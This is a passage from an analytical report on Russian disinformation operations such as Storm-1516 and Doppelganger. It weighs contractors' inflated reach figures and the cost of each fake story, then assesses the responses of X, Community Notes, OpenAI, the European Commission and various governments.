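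An earlier leak contained objectives that were more political. According to the German research centre CeMAS (2024), the agency's goals for Germany included an approval rating. Opinion polls can measure this, and it is closer to real influence than a count of web pages. But ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the contractor, who can then take credit for any change the client likes.

The agency's output figures are the least informative. It counted 33.9 million comments and 39,899 "content units" on social media in the first four months of 2024, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. That is about 280,000 comments a day from a firm with eight "commentators" and a bot farm operator, so software must have posted nearly all of them, or someone inflated the number. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many people read the comments.

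### Western exposure as a selling point

Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, had access to about 3,000 files from the earlier leak. He described them in a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet listed 163 press reports about the agency's work. A promotional video for Russia's Presidential Administration mentioned the exposure and the name Doppelganger in its opening sentence. In some of its reports, the agency boasted of its press coverage before giving any figures on what it had done.

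Rid concludes that the agency's most important audience was its client, and that anxious Western coverage helped it to win money. To explain why, he compares two Russian operations from 2016. Military intelligence officers who leaked stolen Democratic emails could point to the headlines as proof of success. The Internet Research Agency had only modest engagement figures, so it would have had little to boast about without exposure. Rid found the same problem in Cold War intelligence services, whose officers later admitted that, to get money and promotions, they had overstated how easily they could measure an effect.

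Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*. They judged that people had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had used Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position. They appear to have worked from the same leak as Rid, so their study does not independently confirm Rid's conclusion.

*Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), which draws on hacked correspondence that The Insider obtained later, reports that the agency kept a folder for the Presidential Administration titled "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group". The folder held both American politicians' reposts of the yacht story and articles debunking it. Lyndell attributes the story to the Doppelganger team, while VIGINUM lists it under Storm-1516, and Rid thought the theme had not started with Russians. The agency may have helped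 to spread the story, or it may have claimed another team's success as its own. Rid found the agency's internal claims so careless that he would not accept them as proof of what it had done.

None of this proves that the Kremlin paid more because of the coverage, since an official can read press clippings as sceptically as Rid did. Lyndell concludes that the team has had more failures than successes. It has still been operating since 2022, so a contractor can evidently survive for years without a convincing record.

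Dougan's hacked messages complicate Rid's argument. He proudly sent the Washington Post's article on his work with the GRU to all his friends and even to people he barely knew, according to Lyndell's article on the messages. But he earned virtually nothing from his work for Russia. By 2026 he was broke, and the security officials he offered his services to had grown tired of him. Bernhard also describes Dougan's quarrels with his superiors. Dougan evidently enjoyed the fame, and the think tank that financed him may have profited from it.

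### What low prices imply

The two known prices are $100 for AlphaFox78's post on X and about 620 euros for the article in The South African. AlphaFox78 said Simeon Boikov had paid him about ten times, at first for memes and later for political material. Both prices come from people who admitted taking money, and influencers with larger audiences may charge much more.

A story might cost only about $2,650, assuming ten posts at $100 each, one article at about $650, and $1,000 for a performer and a video. If it gets 8.1 million views, NewsGuard's average for claims about France and Germany, that is 33 cents per thousand views. Under the middle assumptions used earlier for the March 2026 post, it would reach 648,000 people in the target country. If one in 10,000 of them changed their mind, that would be about 65 people, at a cost of about $41 each. Salaries, servers and hundreds of websites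 would raise the total, perhaps tenfold to $26,500, which a government at war could still easily afford.

A sponsor might also think a story is worth buying for a tiny chance of a large effect. If a $26,500 story had a one in a million chance of blocking a $60 billion aid package, it would reduce expected aid by $60,000, more than twice its cost. Nobody could measure a chance that small, so the sponsor couldn't tell whether the story was worth the money.

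Russia's continued spending on the fakes is weak evidence that they work, because at these prices a tiny effect, or just the hope of one, could justify the expense. Rising output is equally poor evidence, because operators may release more stories when each becomes cheaper to make or when earlier ones have failed.

### Who gains from a large figure

Contractors have the clearest motive to exaggerate, since they want their clients to keep paying. They can do this without inventing any views. The SDA's total for the Burj Khalifa story, for example, added domestic audiences and refutations to views abroad. Clients can limit this by opening the links and asking for separate figures, which the SDA did provide. But the officials who receive such a report may also want to impress their own superiors.

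Companies that track disinformation, such as NewsGuard, Alethea and Graphika, sell data or monitoring, which customers have more reason to buy when the threat looks large. Even if every number is correct, this incentive can influence which stories analysts examine, how long a period their totals cover and whether they lead with a total or an average. Their figures are easier to check than a contractor's because rivals and journalists can look up public posts. A company that raises false alarms may also lose customers. Some companies publish results that make the threat look smaller. For example, Graphika's analysis of the Yandex strikes undermined a theory that had made Russian accounts seem more important.

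Non-profit groups face a milder version of the same pressure. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a Brussels organisation that investigated Doppelganger, points out that every exposure uses staff time and legal fees from a limited budget and can put researchers at risk. A group that has accepted that expense and risk has good reason to tell its donors that the operation mattered. But it also has reason to choose important operations to investigate, so a large figure may simply reflect a sensible choice.

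Governments can gain from both large and small figures. Large ones help to justify sanctions, new laws and bigger budgets, while small ones reassure voters and make countermeasures look effective. VIGINUM, for example, can benefit both from reporting that fakes had little visibility in the municipal elections and from warning about 2027. Opposition politicians may prefer small figures if they think the government uses Russian fakes to discredit its critics. The best protection against skewed figures is to publish the evidence, as VIGINUM did in its 2025 study, which listed all 77 claims with links to archived copies. Ukraine wants its allies to take Russian fakes seriously, but its counter-disinformation centre gave only a cautious minimum for the views of the operations it had found, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to produce the largest possible number.

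Newsrooms need stories people will read, and a fake that hardly anyone saw rarely makes one. After Rid and three colleagues published an article warning against hype, several journalists thanked him privately because they now had something to show editors who wanted the next big disinformation story. Reporters can resist this pressure by explaining where a number comes from. RFE/RL stated that it could not verify the 86 million views, and RBC-Ukraine's *Russia creates fake Wikipedia-style sites to influence AI and users* (2026) noted that participants in the network had produced some of those views. Babel gave the total but left this out, and neither Ukrainian outlet mentioned that nearly half the views were in Russia.

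Several newspapers have reported the figure of 86 million, but all of them took it from the SDA, the firm with the most to gain from a large number. Their reports therefore don't independently confirm it.

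## How did X and other platforms respond to the exposure?

X acted against some of the accounts that spread Storm-1516's stories, but it soon restored the most important one, and other accounts were spreading new fakes by the summer of 2026. Its best-known step was to suspend Johnny Midnight, the account behind almost 60 of the stories, after reporters asked about it and before Bloomberg had published anything. X restored the account a week later without comment, according to Meduza.

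While Bloomberg's reporters were working, X also removed about 20 accounts that often spread the stories, according to the summary of the podcast *The Russian Operation Using AI Fakes to Target Voters*. X declined to comment to Bloomberg, so it is unclear whether the reporters' questions led to these removals. X had also made mass suspensions in March and early April 2026, and may have removed some of the 20 accounts then.

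| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | The European Commission fines X 120 million euros |
| March and early April 2026 | X carries out mass suspensions |
| During Bloomberg's reporting | X suspends Johnny Midnight and restores it a week later. It also removes about 20 frequent spreaders |
| Late April 2026 | Bloomberg publishes its investigation |
| 30 July to 17 August 2026 | Accounts with earlier ties to Storm-1516 spread four fakes about the Baltic states |
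| 8 October 2026 | OpenAI reports banning accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian operation |
| 14 October 2026 | X announces that it has suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia |
| 20 and 21 October 2026 | Fakes about James Talarico appear, and X suspends two of the accounts that spread them |

Johnny Midnight's suspension probably did little to hinder the operators. Even when a new story came out every day, the account's usual share would have been only about two a week, and the operators could have used other accounts for those. X has not explained why it suspended the account or why it restored it. X may have decided that the account broke no rules, or the account's owner may have appealed successfully.

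### Did the operation slow down afterwards?

The exposure did not stop Storm-1516. Gnidaproject's list for April and May 2026 has 32 entries for the operation, or about one every two days. Bloomberg had counted almost one a day in late March and early April. The exposure may not explain the lower rate, because the two counts may follow different rules and Hungary's election in April removed the reason for many of the earlier stories.

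The Baltic fakes are better evidence about X's enforcement. DFRLab found that X accounts with known links to Storm-1516 started or joined in spreading them more than three months after Bloomberg's article. So X had either left at least some of the known distributors in place or let them return. The finding doesn't show whether these accounts reached as many people as before.

Comparing views per story before and after the loss of the 20 accounts would help show whether it reduced the stories' reach. NewsGuard's average of about 8 million views per claim covers stories about France and Germany up to February 2026. If the same method gave an average of 4 million for stories from the following autumn, the loss of the accounts could explain the drop. But a change in X's recommendations or less engaging stories could also explain it, so a researcher would need to check whether the lost accounts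 had previously brought in that many views.

### The 13,000 accounts suspended in October

The largest action X announced after the article came on 14 October 2026, less than three weeks before the American midterm elections. The company said it had suspended 13,000 accounts belonging to influence operations linked to Iran, China and Russia. The accounts had used fake identities to post and promote political content about candidates from different parties. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X did not disclose how many accounts it linked to each country.

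Without that breakdown, researchers can learn almost nothing about Storm-1516 from the number. The Russian share could be 12,000 accounts or 200, and those accounts could have belonged to Doppelganger or Matryoshka, which were also active before the midterms. A list of the suspended accounts, like the one Twitter shared of the Internet Research Agency's accounts, would let researchers check them against those known to have spread Storm-1516's stories.

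The sweep appears to have missed part of the network. Six days later, an account created in September posted the first fakes about Talarico, and three large accounts picked up the story. All four accounts already existed when X announced the suspensions, and the three large ones had spread earlier Storm-1516 material, according to NPR.

X's rules may explain why such large accounts remain on the platform. The company found the 13,000 accounts under its policy against spam and coordinated fake activity. A real person with a real following who takes money to post a fake story is harder to catch under that policy. One of the three large accounts had openly asked for paid partnerships on X, but the company cannot see a $100 transfer made elsewhere.

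X also set out its election rules, which cover false information about how, when or where to vote, as well as intimidation and attempts to suppress turnout, according to an Al Jazeera article carried by Grenada Chronicle, *X suspends 13,000 accounts, alleging foreign influence ahead of US midterms* (2026). A false accusation against a candidate does not clearly fall under any of these. X said it could add its own labels to posts in urgent cases, but only if the posts broke its election rules.

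### How fast X acted on the Talarico fakes

X acted faster in October than in the spring. The fakes about Talarico appeared on Tuesday 20 October, and by late Wednesday X had suspended the account that first posted them and one of the three large accounts. The other two had taken down their posts. NPR does not report why they did, or whether X acted on its own or after a tip.

By then, a large audience had seen the story. Roughly two thirds of the 1.3 million views that Shalev later reported came in the first 24 hours. Other accounts had begun pasting the large accounts' posts into replies to politicians and journalists, and suspending the first account did not remove those copies.

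The best chance to contain the story was in the roughly 12 hours before the large accounts posted it. X had already publicly labeled the first account as one that might be using a proxy, a service that can hide a user's location. The account was also new and got 15 immediate reposts. Together with the possibly disguised location, these signs were suspicious, and X could see all of them during that time. The label alone would not have justified a suspension, since many ordinary people use proxies.

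Copies of the fake about Sherrod Brown also stayed online after the original posts were removed. MPR News reported that copies were still up about two weeks after X announced its mass suspension.

### How X decides which Community Notes to show

X relies heavily on Community Notes, corrections that its users write and rate. A note appears under a post only after raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. Raters can call it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), but X does not simply take the average. In its basic form, the company's published method fits this formula to all the ratings:

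Expected rating = μ + g + h + (r × n)

Here μ is the average rating across all notes, g is how generous the rater tends to be, and h is the note's helpfulness score. The last two terms represent the viewpoints of the rater (r) and the note (n). The software infers these from past ratings, so that people who usually disagree get opposite signs. X generally shows a note if it has at least five ratings and h reaches 0.40.

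Suppose the average rating is 0.2, all raters are equally generous, and each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Someone writes a note saying that nobody had bought the two yachts. All raters at +1 find it helpful, and all raters at −1 find it unhelpful. The formula fits these ratings exactly if n is 0.5 and h is 0.3, so X doesn't show the note. The result is the same if 900 of 1,000 raters are at +1, because the formula attributes their approval to their viewpoint. If the raters at −1 had instead given the note 0.6 on average, h would be 0.6 and the note would appear. X's actual system uses several versions of this model and pulls all scores towards zero, so real values would differ.

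This makes it hard for one political camp, or a group of bots with similar rating habits, to publish a misleading note. It also lets a camp hostile to Zelensky keep an accurate note from appearing.

### Why most of the fakes had no note

Bloomberg found that fewer than 20 percent of the nearly 200 fakes it identified carried a Community Note. The podcast summary calls these items both "fakes" and "posts", so it is unclear whether the figure counts stories or individual posts. If the reporters checked only one post per story, they may have missed notes on other posts of the same story. They could also have missed notes added after they looked.

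Even so, a low share is unsurprising. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that more than 90 percent of all notes never appeared publicly. The share of almost 20 percent for these stories might even be above average for misleading posts, but nobody can calculate that average without knowing how many misleading posts there are.

Note writers also need evidence, which is scarce on the first day of an invented scandal. The earliest fact-check of the yacht story that PolitiFact listed came more than a week after the video. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes on posts tied to a wider misleading narrative were twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other notes. Storm-1516's repeated stories about Zelensky's property fit that description. A note writer can at least quote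 a company's denial when a fake says the company sold Zelensky something, but has nothing comparable to check when the source is an anonymous witness to a private meeting.

Note writers can attach a note to an image or video instead of a single post, and X then tries to show the note wherever the same file appears. This makes the number of posts less of an obstacle. It would work for Storm-1516's videos, but not for posts that only retell the accusation in words. X may also fail to recognize an edited copy of a video.

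### What a note does to a post's spread

Notes reduce sharing, but most arrive late. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes. They compared each post that received a visible note with a weighted mix of similar posts that did not, to estimate how it would have done without the note.

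| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | About 46% | About 12% |
| Likes | About 44% | About 13% |
| Views | About 14% | About 6% |

The two columns differ because notes appear after many of the reposts have already happened. If a note cuts later reposts by 46 percent but all reposts by only 12 percent, then roughly a quarter of the reposts (12 ÷ 46) were still to come when it appeared. This is approximate because the percentages are averages over very different posts.

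These figures imply that notes have a small effect on Storm-1516's total views. If 20 percent of the operation's views came from posts with a note, and each note cut a post's lifetime views by 6 percent, notes would reduce the total by 1.2 percent. If notes appeared on the most-viewed posts, and these accounted for half of all views, the reduction would be 3 percent. If every post got a note, but no sooner than now, it would be 6 percent.

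Adding notes faster would reduce reposts more than views. Twenty-four hours after the Talarico video was posted, about 443,000 of its eventual 1.3 million views were still to come. If a note added then had cut those views by 14 percent, it would have prevented about 62,000 of them, or 5 percent of the total. A note in the first hour could have prevented many more views, especially by making the large accounts hesitate to share the video, but the study's averages can't show how many.

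The operation's structure may also make notes less effective. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened chains of reposts but did not reduce how widely a post spread at each step, so a note mainly discourages people further down the chain. The accounts that Storm-1516 controls or pays will share a post with or without a note, so a note would probably not shrink the first round of reposts much.

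A view with a note is still better than one without, because the reader sees the correction next to the fake. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment, specific warnings greatly reduced the deepfake's influence. But participants read the warning before watching, while a note appears below the post and many users scroll past it. Notes therefore probably help more than the drop in views alone would indicate, but less than the warnings did in that experiment.

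Other platforms have adopted similar systems, though not in response to Bloomberg. Meta ended its partnerships with American fact-checkers in 2025 and introduced notes based on X's method. TikTok began adding user-written "Footnotes" in the United States the same year. If these systems also require agreement between raters with opposing views, fakes that provoke partisan disagreement will be hard to correct there too.

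### X's account of its own enforcement

X has cited far larger numbers than 13,000. It told British members of parliament that it had suspended 800 million accounts in a year, and that Russia was the most active state in trying to manipulate the platform. That total exceeds the number of people who use X in a month, so many of the accounts must have been spam or automated sign-ups that hardly anyone saw.

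X's 800 million suspensions in a year average about 2.2 million a day, so the 13,000 it announced in October equal less than nine minutes of suspensions. X therefore runs a huge system for removing cheap fake accounts, which probably catches many of Storm-1516's bots. But the operation can replace bots easily, and its reach depends more on accounts with large followings, such as Johnny Midnight. Suspending 30 such accounts could damage the operation far more than suspending 800 million others.

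X's statement about Russia is more relevant because it shows that X regards Russian manipulation as a serious problem. But it covers all Russian operations, and X gave no figure for Storm-1516. X's takedown of suspected Chinese accounts in 2026 shows that X can find state-linked networks when it looks for them, but it provides no other evidence about Storm-1516.

### What AI companies can cut off

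OpenAI banned accounts in a Russian operation that resembles Storm-1516 in several ways. OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Some of the claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

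*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw signs of a connection between Dark Clark and an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to Prigozhin's influence operations. OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific known group. Storm-1516 also has roots in Prigozhin's network, and both operations use forged documents, but these similarities are not enough to treat them as one operation.

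OpenAI's earlier report on the content farm with ties to Rybar is more closely connected to Storm-1516, because some of the farm's material leads to accounts that distribute Storm-1516's stories. Banning the farm's ChatGPT accounts would have made its posts more expensive to write, but would not have removed Johnny Midnight or any other account from X.

Bans also have limited effect on operators who can get other tools. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the people behind Dark Clark were already using virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide their location, and could try to open new accounts that way. Recorded Future reported in 2025 that Dougan's CopyCop sites used modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers. Meta had made the model available for download, so no company can switch off those copies. AI companies may contribute most by publishing evidence, since they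 can see an operator's drafts and internal reports, which X never sees.

### The European Union's fine

The European Commission fined X 120 million euros on 5 December 2025, almost five months before Bloomberg's article. It was the first fine under the DSA, and it concerned transparency, not any false story. The Commission gave three grounds:

- X sells its blue checkmark to anyone who pays and presents these accounts as "verified" without meaningfully checking who is behind them. The Commission considered this deceptive.
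- X's public archive of advertisements lacks important information, such as what an advertisement is about and who paid for it, and is slow and difficult to use.
- X puts unnecessary obstacles in the way of researchers who are entitled to public data.

Each of these affects what outsiders can learn about Storm-1516. The Johnny Midnight account, for example, has a blue checkmark, although its owner is not publicly known. The DSA does not require X to verify its users, but it forbids the company to imply falsely that it has verified them. A complete advertising archive could show whether anyone paid to promote the March 2026 post about Zelensky and Epstein to users in the European Union.

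The fine may have little effect on Storm-1516. If X changed the label on paid accounts, readers might trust those accounts less, but X could keep ranking their posts higher. The Commission gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark, and 90 to submit a plan on advertising and data. Those deadlines fell in the spring of 2026, around the time of Bloomberg's reporting, so any change X made then could have had more than one cause.

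Another, more directly relevant part of the Commission's investigation opened in December 2023 and covers illegal content and X's measures against the manipulation of information, including whether Community Notes work well enough. It was still open when Bloomberg released its podcast in May 2026. The law requires very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate and to take reasonable steps against them, so the Commission could find a violation without proving that a fake changed anyone's vote. X could argue in its defense that it suspends hundreds of millions of accounts a year, though the Commission could point to a known distributor of dozens of fakes who was back after a week.

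Even a strict decision would apply only in the European Union. X could comply by changing what users in France see without changing the American feed.

### What governments tell the platforms

French authorities pass technical details of fakes to the platforms while an operation is under way, as they did during the municipal elections. VIGINUM cannot order X to delete anything, so removal depends on the platform's cooperation. VIGINUM also cannot show how much the approach helped, because it has no election in which it stayed silent to compare with.

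The United States has dismantled much of its equivalent system. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation that April. In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced that she would largely eliminate the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. These changes came well before Bloomberg's article, so fewer American officials had the job of acting on Storm-1516's exposure in 2026.

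The difference between 2024 and 2026 is clearest in how quickly voters got a warning. In October 2024, Storm-1516 circulated a fake video of someone tearing up Trump ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The next day, the FBI and two other agencies publicly attributed it to Russian actors. On the eve of the 2026 election, 13 days after the Talarico fakes appeared, Shalev had still found no statement from the agencies naming Russia.

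Some contact between the agencies and election officials continued. On 15 October 2026 intelligence officials tried to brief election staff on foreign threats, in what would have been the first such briefing in more than two years, but could not set up a secure connection. They postponed it, and one official hoped to hold it the following week, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, citing the New York Times. The delay probably did little harm, since such briefings usually provide background and rarely require immediate action.

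When these units close, platforms lose public warnings and information they cannot collect themselves. An intelligence service may be able to trace a payment to an influencer or read an operator's messages, while X can see only what accounts do on its own site. Researchers at Clemson, Alethea and Graphika now do much of the public work of identifying fakes in American elections. They recognised the Talarico videos within days from the accounts that spread them, but this method works best once those accounts have begun to post.
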